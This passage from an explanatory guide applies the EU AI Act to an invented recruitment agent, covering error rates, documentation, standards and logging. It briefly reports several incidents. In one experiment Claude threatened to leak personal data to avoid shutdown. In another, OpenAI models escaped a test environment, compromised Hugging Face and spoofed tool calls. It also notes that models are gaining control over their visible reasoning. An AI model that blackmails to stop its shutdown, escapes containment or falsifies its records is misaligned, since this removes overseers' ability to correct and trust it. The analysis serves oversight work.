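Even a 1% error rate per step would affect many applications, because the recruitment agent takes about 20 steps on each. If errors are independent, about 82% of applications (0.99²⁰) would have no errors. The other 18%, or about 546 of the 3,000 applications each month, would have at least one.

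| Accuracy per step | Applications without an error | Applications with at least one error, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81.8% | 546 |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 59 |
| 99.95% | 99.0% | 30 |

To get 99% of applications through without an error, the agent can afford only one wrong step in about 2,000.

The calculation assumes that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents doing long tasks, describes this assumption as a useful starting point that experiments have not confirmed. Failures cluster at particular stages, and runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

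One reason is that agents build on their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs on three benchmarks by hand and estimated that agents repeating earlier errors accounted for roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in simulated household tasks. The estimates are rough because whether a given step was correct is partly a matter of opinion. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes another reason, which is that a small wrong action can limit what the agent can do later. For instance, once the recruitment agent has marked someone as rejected, it may never open the file again.

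Clustering of errors changes how many applications contain errors, but not the average number of wrong steps. At 99% accuracy, the agent's 60,000 monthly steps include about 600 errors. If each error falls in a different application, 600 applications are affected. If failing runs go wrong at every step, only 30 applications are affected, but each has 20 errors. The figure of 546 therefore probably overstates how many applications contain an error and understates how bad the worst ones are.

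Errors can also be linked across applications, which matters more for fundamental rights. An agent that misreads a foreign degree will probably misread it every time. The monthly total may be no higher than if the errors were random, but almost all of these errors affect one group of applicants. The provider therefore also needs to count errors by group.

Finally, the calculation treats all errors alike. A failed web search that the agent notices and repeats harms nobody, while a report on the wrong person can lose someone a job. The estimate is that something goes wrong in 546 applications, but the number of people wrongly rejected could be much smaller.

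### Whether accuracy and robustness suit agents

All these figures depend on someone being able to tell whether a step is right. This is easy for the background check, because the report is either on the applicant or on someone else. It is much harder for the ranking, since two good recruiters may disagree about who the best candidate is.

Gardhouse and colleagues base much of their criticism of Article 15 on this problem. Accuracy requires a clear standard of correctness, and many tasks people give agents have none. Their example is an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. They don't think the consistency requirement helps, because assessors usually measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same faults as those measures.

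They consider robustness the best of the Act's measures for agents because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions, but they object that the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults. An agent can pursue its goal by unacceptable means even when every component works. In an Anthropic experiment they describe, Claude had access to a simulated company's emails, learned that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in Article 15, though they analyse high-risk systems in general.

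Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 15 is supplemented by Article 9, which applies for the whole life of the system and covers risks to people even if no accuracy score reveals them. Nannini and colleagues add that the draft standard for Article 9 requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they look for risks. Gardhouse and colleagues call Article 9 a "partial corrective" but point out that it covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so harm from interactions that nobody foresaw may fall outside it. They give the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense.

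The critics are right that a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of an agent. But Article 9 of the Act lets the provider choose metrics that suit the system's purpose, and some of these work without a correct answer to compare against. For example, the provider can submit the same application 20 times, or change only the applicant's name, and count how often the outcome changes. Article 9 doesn't require such demanding tests, however, so a provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99% per step and leave the employer to find out that about 546 applications a month contain an error. The harmonised standards could prevent this if their final versions require providers to measure whole runs.

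### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows who must do this under Article 27. For most Annex III systems, the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

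The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. A city council that used the recruitment agent would therefore have to carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it hired ten times as many people. Because the requirement depends on the deployer and not on the job, a private hospital would apparently have to carry one out even when hiring accountants.

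The assessment must contain:

- a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it intends to use the system
- the kinds of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

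The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a template that the EU's AI Office must develop. Since the July 2026 amendment, the deployer can refer to its GDPR data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two assessments overlap.

Unlike the provider's risk management, the assessment is largely a one-off. The duty applies to the first use, and in similar cases the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The deployer must update the information if it considers that something has changed, but Article 27 sets no review date and doesn't specify whether the deployer must notify the authority of the update. This suits a system that stays the same, but the recruitment agent's rankings can shift with its notes on past hires, and a council that has filed its assessment might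 have no reason to review it.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that public authorities can examine a system more rigorously before deploying it. On this view, the council could run the agent on last year's applications and compare the agent's choices with those of the council's recruiters before letting it write to anyone.

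## Writing the technical documentation and showing conformity

Before release, the provider must record the risks it found, the limits it set and the tests it ran in the technical file that Article 11 of the AI Act requires. The file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess certain high-risk systems. Employers receive instructions for use instead, and Article 11 gives applicants no right to see the file.

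Under Article 18, the provider must keep the file for ten years after placing the system on the market. If the software company starts selling its recruitment agent in January 2028, an authority can ask for the file until January 2038. By then the supplier will probably have retired the model, so the authority could not run the agent, whereas an inspector can still take apart a ten-year-old lift. The recorded test results may be the only evidence left of how the agent behaved.

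### The nine items of Annex IV

Annex IV sets out the minimum contents of the file.

| Item | What the provider must describe | Example from the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, connections to other software, user interface, instructions for use | The five tools it can use |
| 2. Design and development | Design choices and reasons for them, architecture, parts from other companies, data, oversight measures, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Why background reports affect the ranking |
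| 3. Functioning and control | Abilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Accuracy on foreign degrees |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the metrics suit this system | Why the provider counts errors per application |
| 5. Risk management | The whole Article 9 process | Mistaken identity and the measures against it |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the system's life | A new model or tool |
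| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used in their place | The provider's own method of testing for bias |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The signed declaration |
| 9. Monitoring after release | How the provider will check performance in use, including a monitoring plan | Monthly error counts by group of applicants |

Item 2 usually takes the most work. It includes the logs and reports of all tests, and the people responsible must date and sign the reports. The provider must also explain how it used or modified other companies' models, which is difficult if it cannot get the facts from them. Punzi and colleagues found that even open-source models can be too opaque to explain, so secrecy is only part of this problem. The recruitment system they studied leaves the final decision to human recruiters. The agent in this example also sends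 the rejections, so its provider has more to describe.

The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan in item 9 by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for high-risk systems begin to apply to recruitment.

Smaller firms can supply the same nine items in a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The July 2026 amendment extended this option to a new category, "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies that are too big to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees. They must also have either annual turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The number of people a system affects does not change eligibility, so a start-up with 12 employees could use the simplified form for an agent that screens applicants for a hundred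 large employers.

### Records about data

Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. The provider must record where the data came from, how it prepared them, what assumptions it made, and which biases and gaps it looked for. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

For systems developed without training a model, these rules apply only to the test data. It is unclear whether that includes a provider that buys a trained model and writes instructions for it, because the provider has not trained a model itself, but its agent depends entirely on training that someone else did. A cautious provider would document the test data in full and record what the model's maker has disclosed about the rest of the data. For instance, the provider could state how many of the 3,000 applications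 in a test set came from people over 50 or with foreign degrees.

Some tests for discrimination need data on health or ethnicity, which the GDPR gives extra protection. Article 4a, added in the July amendment, allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access, share the data with nobody else, delete them after correcting the bias and record why they needed them. Deployers can now do the same but are not required to. The article mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which fits the recruitment agent because of its notes on past hires.

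### The quality management system

The technical file describes one system, while the quality management system in Article 17 covers how the company works. It includes written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and contact with authorities, and specifies who is accountable for each. One procedure might prevent an engineer from changing the agent's instructions until a colleague has approved the change and repeated the tests.

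The company can adapt these procedures to its size, provided it keeps the level of protection the Act requires. Small and medium-sized firms may also follow some parts in a simplified way, but small mid-caps and small subsidiaries of large groups may not.

### Who checks the system

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment:

- For areas 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment, the provider checks its own system.
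- For biometric systems, the provider can choose to do so only if it has applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, to all the technical requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, even if the system also appears in Annex III.

The provider of the recruitment agent follows the three steps in Annex VI, none of which requires a new test of the agent. It first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical file to see whether the agent meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and planned monitoring of the agent match the file.

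One of the Act's recitals justifies self-assessment, at least in the initial phase, because professional certifiers have limited experience and the risks are different in nature. But self-assessment lets the company that profits from the sale decide whether its own evidence is good enough.

Buscemi and colleagues distinguish between controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure what a system does. They consider both necessary, but all seven of their checks for human oversight are controls, including the one that confirms a person can take over at any time. Five of their seven robustness checks are tests. A provider could therefore complete the whole list without measuring whether a recruiter manages to stop the agent before it sends an email.

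### The declaration, the CE mark and the database

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance. The declaration identifies the system, states that it complies with the Act, and lists any harmonised standards used. If the system processes personal data, the declaration also states that it complies with data protection law. The provider then adds the CE mark, which for software can be a digital mark that users can easily reach through the interface.

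Before the sale, the provider must also register itself and the agent in the EU database under Article 49. The public entry includes the agent's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Public authorities that use the agent must register as deployers.

The 2026 amendment shortened the entry for systems that appear in Annex III but fall under an exception. Their providers still have to state which exception they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. The European Union defends the change in Recital 22 as proportionate, because these systems pose no significant risk and authorities can still ask for the full assessment. That argument is reasonable if the provider has applied the exception correctly. If it hasn't, customers and campaigners are less likely to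 notice the mistake, because the summary of reasons was the part of the entry most likely to reveal it.

### What a harmonised standard does

The Act sets out in general terms what a system must achieve, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985. The Commission requests a standard from a European standards organisation, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard benefit from a presumption of conformity. The Commission explained to the European Ombudsman that this means the law automatically treats them as compliant. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses a different solution has to show that it works.

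Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the committee's quality management standard as the first to support the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

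| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Unfinished |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | Unfinished |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Unfinished |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Unfinished |
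| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | 10 | Unfinished |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Unfinished |

Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that none of the six drafts had reached public enquiry, when a wider group can comment. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish by the end of the year and planned to publish the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry vote. The Commission must then review each one. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect, so even a standard adopted in spring 2027 might leave providers only about half a year to apply it.

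The recruitment agent's provider can therefore use a harmonised standard for the first step of its self-assessment, the check on quality management. For now, it must devise its own solutions for risk management, logging, transparency and oversight, and describe them under item 7 of the file. Makers of biometric systems cannot choose to assess themselves, because no standards for the technical requirements have been cited.

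### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the EU has not cited the standard in the Official Journal under the Act.

The two standards also have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and the organisation sets many of its own objectives. Buscemi and colleagues point out that it sets requirements for processes but provides no procedures for verifying compliance with the AI Act. The European standard is for providers, and Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes its draft as designed specifically to cover Article 17 comprehensively. A software company with an ISO certificate can reuse many of its procedures, but it has to compare them with Article 17 point by point.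 Complying with either standard cannot show that a particular agent ranks applicants fairly.

### The dispute over how standards are made

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the public should be able to find out who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and make consultants name their clients. It also complained that a few large companies dominate the writing of standards.

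The European Commission replied that standard-setting is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven Commission officials observe the AI committee, and the Commission reviews every standard before citing it, but it cannot dictate the technical content. The campaigners had asked for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission said it held no documents showing them. In an earlier reply, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that fundamental rights might appear to be a new challenge for product standards, and added that far more civil-society groups and rights experts were taking part than usual for such work. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including trade unions and equality bodies, that could comment on the quality management draft.

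The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and was working to involve civil society more. But she urged it, in a non-binding suggestion, to use the means it has to make the standards organisations more open. Her office publicised the suggestion two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

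Openness matters more for some of these standards than for others. Rules on how a company approves design changes are mostly technical. But a standard on bias could influence how large a difference between groups of applicants a provider may accept, which is as much a political choice as an engineering one. The Commission reviews the text when it is nearly final, so groups that represent applicants need to see such a choice earlier if they are to change it.

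### What an agent's file has to add

Annex IV doesn't mention prompts or tool calls, but its general wording covers them. A file that lets a reader understand an agent needs at least:

- the exact version of the model, its settings and whether the supplier can change it without notice
- the system prompt, which is the standing text of instructions that the model receives before each task, with a history of changes
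- a catalogue of tools, with what each can read or change
- the permissions the agent has, including those that the deployer grants
- the memory, including what it stores, for how long and which decisions it affects
- the stopping rules, which make the agent halt or hand over to a person
- test results for whole runs, from opening the CV to sending the email

One page of the recruitment agent's file might look like this, with invented figures.

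| Entry | Recruitment agent, version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks applicants, sends rejections and interview invitations; not for decisions about existing staff |
| Model | Fixed version of 4 November 2027; supplier gives 60 days' notice before withdrawing it |
| System prompt | Version 41, full text attached; last change: ignore gaps in employment |
| Tools and permissions | Applicant database: read, change status, no deletion. Mailbox: write to applicants only. Calendars: read and book. Web search: read. Background checks: order and read |
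| Memory | Notes on hires, kept for 12 months and used in ranking; monthly comparison with rankings made without them |
| Stopping rules | At most 40 steps per application and 200 rejections a day; application on hold if identity details differ or a service fails |
| Whole-run test | 3,000 invented applications: 58 with at least one wrong step, 7 wrongly rejected, none scored on another person's report |
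| Name test | 500 applications, each run under two names: different outcome in 9 |
| Signed | Head of testing, 10 January 2028 |

The name test shows why a result needs an explanation. Nine differences in 500 pairs could mean that the agent discriminates, or only that it is inconsistent. To find out, the provider can run each of the 500 applications twice without changing the name. If the outcome still differs in about nine cases, names are probably not the cause. The provider should also check whether the original nine differences all disadvantage the same group.

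If the employer's IT department gives the agent a mailbox from which it can email anyone, the entry on permissions no longer describes the agent in use.

### How documentation fails

A file can describe every component correctly and still be wrong about what the agent does. According to the page above, the agent puts an application on hold if the identity details differ. Suppose the program compares dates of birth, and a background report arrives without one. The program finds no difference and lets the report through. A provider that checks the file against the law will still find the identity control it expects, and only a test with incomplete reports would expose the gap. The agent's memory can also change its rankings after the tests while the file stays the same.

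Files also go out of date when a supplier updates its model. Many suppliers offer a general model name that always leads to the newest version. If a company uses this name, the model can change suddenly, and the test results in the company's file then describe a different agent. Punzi and colleagues observe that market and financial pressures push companies to adopt the latest technology, so even a company that fixes the version will not keep it for long. The provider can have its software compare the model in use with the one in the file and, if they differ, block the agent until someone has repeated the whole-run tests. The change may also require a new conformity assessment.

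Some providers will be tempted to write the file in the last weeks before release. An engineer asked then why the agent rejects everyone scoring below 62 may give a plausible reason that differs from the one behind the decision a year earlier. Providers can avoid this with little effort by storing each decision alongside the code, with its date and author. The dates matter most for test thresholds, because if the first record of a threshold is later than the test, the provider can't show that it set the threshold in advance, as Article 9 requires.

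## Keeping logs that can reconstruct what an agent did

The technical file records how the agent behaved in tests. When a rejected applicant complains, an investigator needs to know what the agent did with that application, and the best source is usually the agent's log. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep a log, but the provider decides most of what goes in it.

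### What Article 12 requires

*Article 12*, as published online by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The system has to create the entries itself, so a recruiter filling in a spreadsheet after each rejection doesn't satisfy the requirement. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* interprets "lifetime" as the period from deployment to decommissioning, so the duty continues across releases.

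The log must cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

A new note in the recruitment agent's memory is relevant to the first purpose because it can change later rankings. Providers can also use logs to detect drift.

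Article 12 of the Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so it specifies none for a recruitment agent. Logs for remote biometric identification must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that the Act's logging rules don't define a format for an agent session (a single run or conversation). They work for the software company JFrog and propose their own format, but they are right about the law. Article 12 doesn't mention tool calls, and it doesn't expressly require a provider to connect the 20 events that belong to one application. But one required purpose of the log is to help identify risks, and it is of little use for that if nobody can connect a background report to the rejection that followed.

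### How long to keep the log

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 (online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets this duty for providers, and Article 26(6) (in the European Commission's *Article 26*) sets it for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

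Neither article explains what counts as control. If the agent runs on the provider's servers and the employer sees only a dashboard, the duty probably falls mainly on the provider. If the employer runs the agent itself, the provider may hold no logs. Control also limits what authorities can get from a provider, because under Article 21, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that receives a reasoned request need only give access to the logs it controls.

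Six months is short compared with the ten years that the provider must keep the technical file. An applicant the agent rejects in January might not learn until August that the employer ordered a background check, and by then both companies may have deleted the log. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so a careful employer would keep the log at least until the deadline for discrimination claims in its country has passed.

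### The unfinished standards

Two standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common logging capabilities and an information model for recording events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, and StandICT.eu's catalogue of technology standards still lists it as a final draft (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*).

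The second is the European standard prEN 18229-1, which refers to the international one and relates it to the Act. Earlier working drafts also covered transparency and human oversight, but the version released for public enquiry in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Its sections follow the three purposes of Article 12, and one section deals with continually reassessing which events to log. This reassessment suits agents, because each new tool creates new kinds of event.

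CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the draft standard *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. Providers that want to test their logs for a few months before the duties start will therefore have to design them without the final standard.

### What an agent's log needs to contain

Developers can often work out what ordinary software did from a few log entries, because it takes much the same steps each time. This is unreliable with an agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that the same agent can take different steps on the same task, and that whether a step is acceptable may depend on the steps before it. For example, reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an agent that reads the database and then sends an email may have leaked data. The log therefore has to record each step and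 how the steps are connected.

| Field | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Run 1187 | Which events belong to the same application |
| Who started the run | New application for a vacancy opened by recruiter 07 | Whose authority the agent acted on |
| Model version | Version requested and version used | Whether the model was the one in the technical file |
| Prompt and policy versions | System prompt 41, rule set 12 | Which instructions and limits applied |
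| Tool called, with inputs | Background check, ordered with name and date of birth | What the agent requested |
| Result | Report 5530 | What it received |
| Permission relied on | "Background checks: order", granted on 17 January 2028 | Whether the employer had allowed the action |
| Human decision | Name, time and choice, or "none" | Whether a person took part |
| Final effect | Rejection delivered | What changed outside the agent |

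The two model versions come from Kainan and Hershman's format, which records both the model the agent requested and the one that answered. Comparing them would reveal that a supplier had switched a general model name to a newer version. The format also records a tool call and its result as separate events with a shared identifier. If the mailbox crashes while the agent is sending a rejection, the log contains a call without a result, so the provider knows it must check whether the email was sent.

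Kaptein and colleagues recommend that when a program checks each of an agent's actions, the log should record what the program decided and which version of the rules it applied. Two of them work for a company that sells such software. Companies change their rules, so recording the version lets an investigator reproduce the decision under the rules that applied at the time.

In recruitment, the log should also record the version of the CV that the agent scored. The systems Punzi and colleagues describe first extract structured information from the CV and then score it. If the extraction step drops a master's degree, a reviewer can find the reason for the low score only by looking at the extracted version.

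### One rejected applicant

The table shows nine of the 20 events in an invented run. The run began on 14 March 2028 with version 3.2 of the recruitment agent, which rejects applicants who score below 62 and holds each rejection for 24 hours.

| Event | Time | Action | Result | Permission or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Open the CV of applicant 1187 | Text extracted | Database: read |
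| 6 | 10:03:40 | Score, using event 1 | 71 | Cut-off: 62 |
| 7 | 10:03:52 | Order a background check with name and date of birth | Order 5530 accepted | Background checks: order |
| 9 | 10:05:18 | Read report 5530 | Dismissal for fraud in 2021; date of birth missing | Background checks: read |
| 10 | 10:05:19 | Compare dates of birth | No difference found; report accepted | Rule set 12, rule 4 |
| 12 | 10:05:44 | Score again, using events 1 and 9 | 48 | Cut-off: 62 |
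| 18 | 10:06:30 | Write a rejection | Held for 24 hours | Mailbox: write to applicants |
| 19 | 10:06:30, next day | Send the rejection | Delivered; no recruiter had opened it | 93 of 200 rejections that day |
| 20 | 10:06:31, next day | Change status to "rejected" | Saved | Database: change status |

Suppose an authority asks why the agent rejected this applicant and whether anyone could have prevented it. The first score, 71, was above the cut-off. The second, 48, was below it, and the report was the only new input, so the provider can answer that the report very probably caused the rejection. Because scores can vary from run to run, the provider should repeat event 12 several times with and without the report to check.

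Event 10 shows that the safeguard failed because the program treated the missing date of birth as a match. The provider can now search the log for every other report without a date of birth that passed rule 4, and may find applicants who never complained. This search is easy only if the log has a separate field for the result of the comparison.

The log can't establish that the report was about someone else, so the authority has to ask the applicant or the background-check service. The service can use the order number to identify which report to look for.

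The second half of the question is harder to answer. No recruiter opened the rejection during the 24 hours it was held, but the log doesn't show whether any recruiter knew about it or had permission to cancel it.

### Facts that a complete log may not establish

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that such gaps are a general problem, and that even a complete, unaltered log may not establish the fact on which a legal decision depends.

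The argument concerns yes-or-no questions about particular events. Answering one requires a record that classifies the events in legally relevant terms, for example by marking data as personal. The record must also contain the relation the answer depends on, such as where a piece of information came from or who had authority at the time. A bare log lacks both the classification and the relation, because it records only what happened, when, and whether the action was permitted. Janssen gives four examples of such questions, adapted here to the recruitment agent.

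| Question | What a bare log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the employer's systems? | The agent contacted the background-check service | That the message contained personal data and the service belongs to another company |
| Could a recruiter have intervened? | The email left after 24 hours | Who could cancel it, and whether that person had a real chance to |
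| Did information about a disability reach the ranking? | The agent read a request for an interpreter and later ranked the applicant | Whether the ranking used the request |
| Was the permission valid at the time? | The agent used the mailbox | When the employer granted the permission, what it covered and whether the employer had withdrawn it |

Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because Janssen assumes a log that lacks the relevant information and then shows that the log can't supply it. Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if the logs companies keep already had these details, and has designed an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, the first from a bare log, the second from a log that also traces where information came from, and the third from a fully classified and connected record. The July 2026 version of the paper has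 no results.

The sample log is better than a bare one because event 12 lists its inputs, so an investigator can see that the report went into the score. The log doesn't show whether the recruiter had a chance to intervene, but the provider could fix that by adding two fields, one for who could cancel the email and one for when the system notified them. Janssen's criticism is therefore a good reason to choose fields carefully, but it doesn't show that logs are unsuitable as evidence.

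Janssen excludes fairness and discrimination from the argument, although discrimination is probably the most important legal question about a recruitment system. The log entries for one applicant will rarely show whether the agent treats older applicants worse, because that requires comparing many applications. Logs can supply the data for that comparison.

### Recording what people did

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs and tool calls and miss much of what happens between a system and the people who work with it. The paper considers such logs insufficient for compliance with Article 12 when people and high-risk systems work together. It proposes recording, among other things:

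- when authority passes between a person and the system
- the role the system officially has and the role it plays in practice
- the points at which a person checks its work
- how people and the system correct misunderstandings
- who owns the final decision

It illustrates these fields with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot.

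Suppose the employer decides that a recruiter must approve every rejection. Each entry in an ordinary log would contain a name, a time and the word "approved". If the recruiter approved 120 rejections in four minutes, or one every two seconds, the agent is in practice making the decisions, although officially it only makes suggestions. Nobody would notice this from a single entry, so the log would also need to record when the recruiter opened each file and what was on the screen.

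Some existing tools record part of this. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that links each automated decision to the reviewer who approved it and any comments, and presents the link as a way to implement human oversight. The link can't show that the reviewer understood the case. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also calls for evidence of the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention and who the reviewer can escalate a problem to.

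It is less clear than the interaction-trace paper suggests that Article 12 requires any of this. The Act expressly requires a record of who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, which implies that lawmakers considered such a rule and chose not to apply it more widely. But Article 12 also requires logs that help to identify risks, and recruiters who approve everything without reading it are a risk. Recording the paper's fields is therefore good practice, and an authority might come to expect some of them, but a provider that leaves them out has not necessarily broken the law.

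Recording people in such detail also creates problems. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, open-source software for tracing what language-model applications do, to find errors and to comply with Article 12. Its log identifies the customer's organisation but not the individual who oversees the system. Identifying individuals would require changes to the login and logging systems and might conflict with privacy. An employer's system could itself be high-risk under the Annex III entry on monitoring workers if it is meant to evaluate recruiters by how long they spend on each file.

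### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and Kainan and Hershman's format records this text as an event. The text is worth keeping because it can give an investigator a lead, but it is also model output and may not describe the process that produced the decision. A model can be influenced by something it never mentions, or give a reason that made no difference to the result.

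Suppose the text before event 12 mentions only the applicant's lack of experience with payroll software. The CV was the same at event 6, when the agent scored the applicant 71, so this reason can't explain the drop to 48. The recorded inputs and scores are better evidence here than the agent's explanation. An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker evidence, because the model composes it from whatever records it receives then.

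Recent research has found that visible reasoning is becoming less useful as a record, because newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what they do write.

The provider can find a cause more directly by repeating the step with one input changed, as with event 12, but it has to do this before the supplier withdraws the model.

### Protecting the log from changes

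Article 12 doesn't require a tamper-proof log. But the companies that keep the log may also be liable for the rejection, so an authority has reason to ask whether anyone has edited it. A log that someone could have changed unnoticed is much easier to dispute. It can still serve as evidence, since courts and authorities can compare it with other records, such as the applicant's copy of the email. The Help Net Security article, whose author is developing a tool for signing logs, therefore goes too far in saying that such a log has no value as evidence.

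The usual protection relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from pieces of data. Even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and a program signs the entry with a secret key that the agent can't use. If someone later changes the score in event 12 from 48 to 58, the hash in event 13 no longer matches.

This makes edits visible but doesn't prevent a company from deleting the whole log. A provider that holds both the log and the key could also rewrite the entire chain and sign it again. The provider can make such a rewrite detectable by sending the latest hash to the employer every day, because a rewritten chain would not match the employer's copy.

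As Kainan and Hershman explain, a signature shows that a particular signer produced a log record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may have been false or incomplete from the start. A run that bypassed the logging program leaves no entry, so a missing record shouldn't count as evidence that all went well.

For the same reason, the provider should record tool calls at the tool, outside the agent. Kainan and Hershman recount a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. An independent investigation found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If the mailbox keeps its own list of sent messages, an investigator can check the agent's record against it.

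### Runs that cross company boundaries

One application may pass through the systems of the employer, the agent's provider, the model's supplier and the background-check service. Each company may keep a log, but probably no single log covers the whole process. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same problem for decisions that involve several agents, where the evidence is spread over separate logs. The paper proposes a protocol for tracing decisions from one agent to another but leaves its formal specification for future work.

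Surapani and colleagues distinguish between the path of authority and the path of information. In the sample run, authority passed from the employer to the agent, which used it to order the report. Information travelled in the opposite direction, from the service to the agent and into the score. Because the agent was allowed to order and read the report, a log of permissions alone would show nothing wrong. The mistake can be found only by tracing the information.

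If the background-check service uses an agent too, the recruitment agent's provider also has to decide how much of that agent's record to include in its own log. Kaptein and colleagues consider this an unsolved design problem. They suggest passing on at least how sensitive the data were and any restrictions on sharing them, so that the recruitment agent can take these into account in its next steps.

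Without a common protocol, the companies can still agree on a shared reference, such as a run identifier that the agent sends with each order and the service returns with the report. The employer's contract should also give it access to the service's log. If the service's software isn't high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require the service to keep one, and the explanation for the missing date of birth might be gone within days.

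### Storage, privacy and redaction

The recruitment agent's 60,000 events a month add up to 360,000 in six months. The sizes in the table are assumptions.

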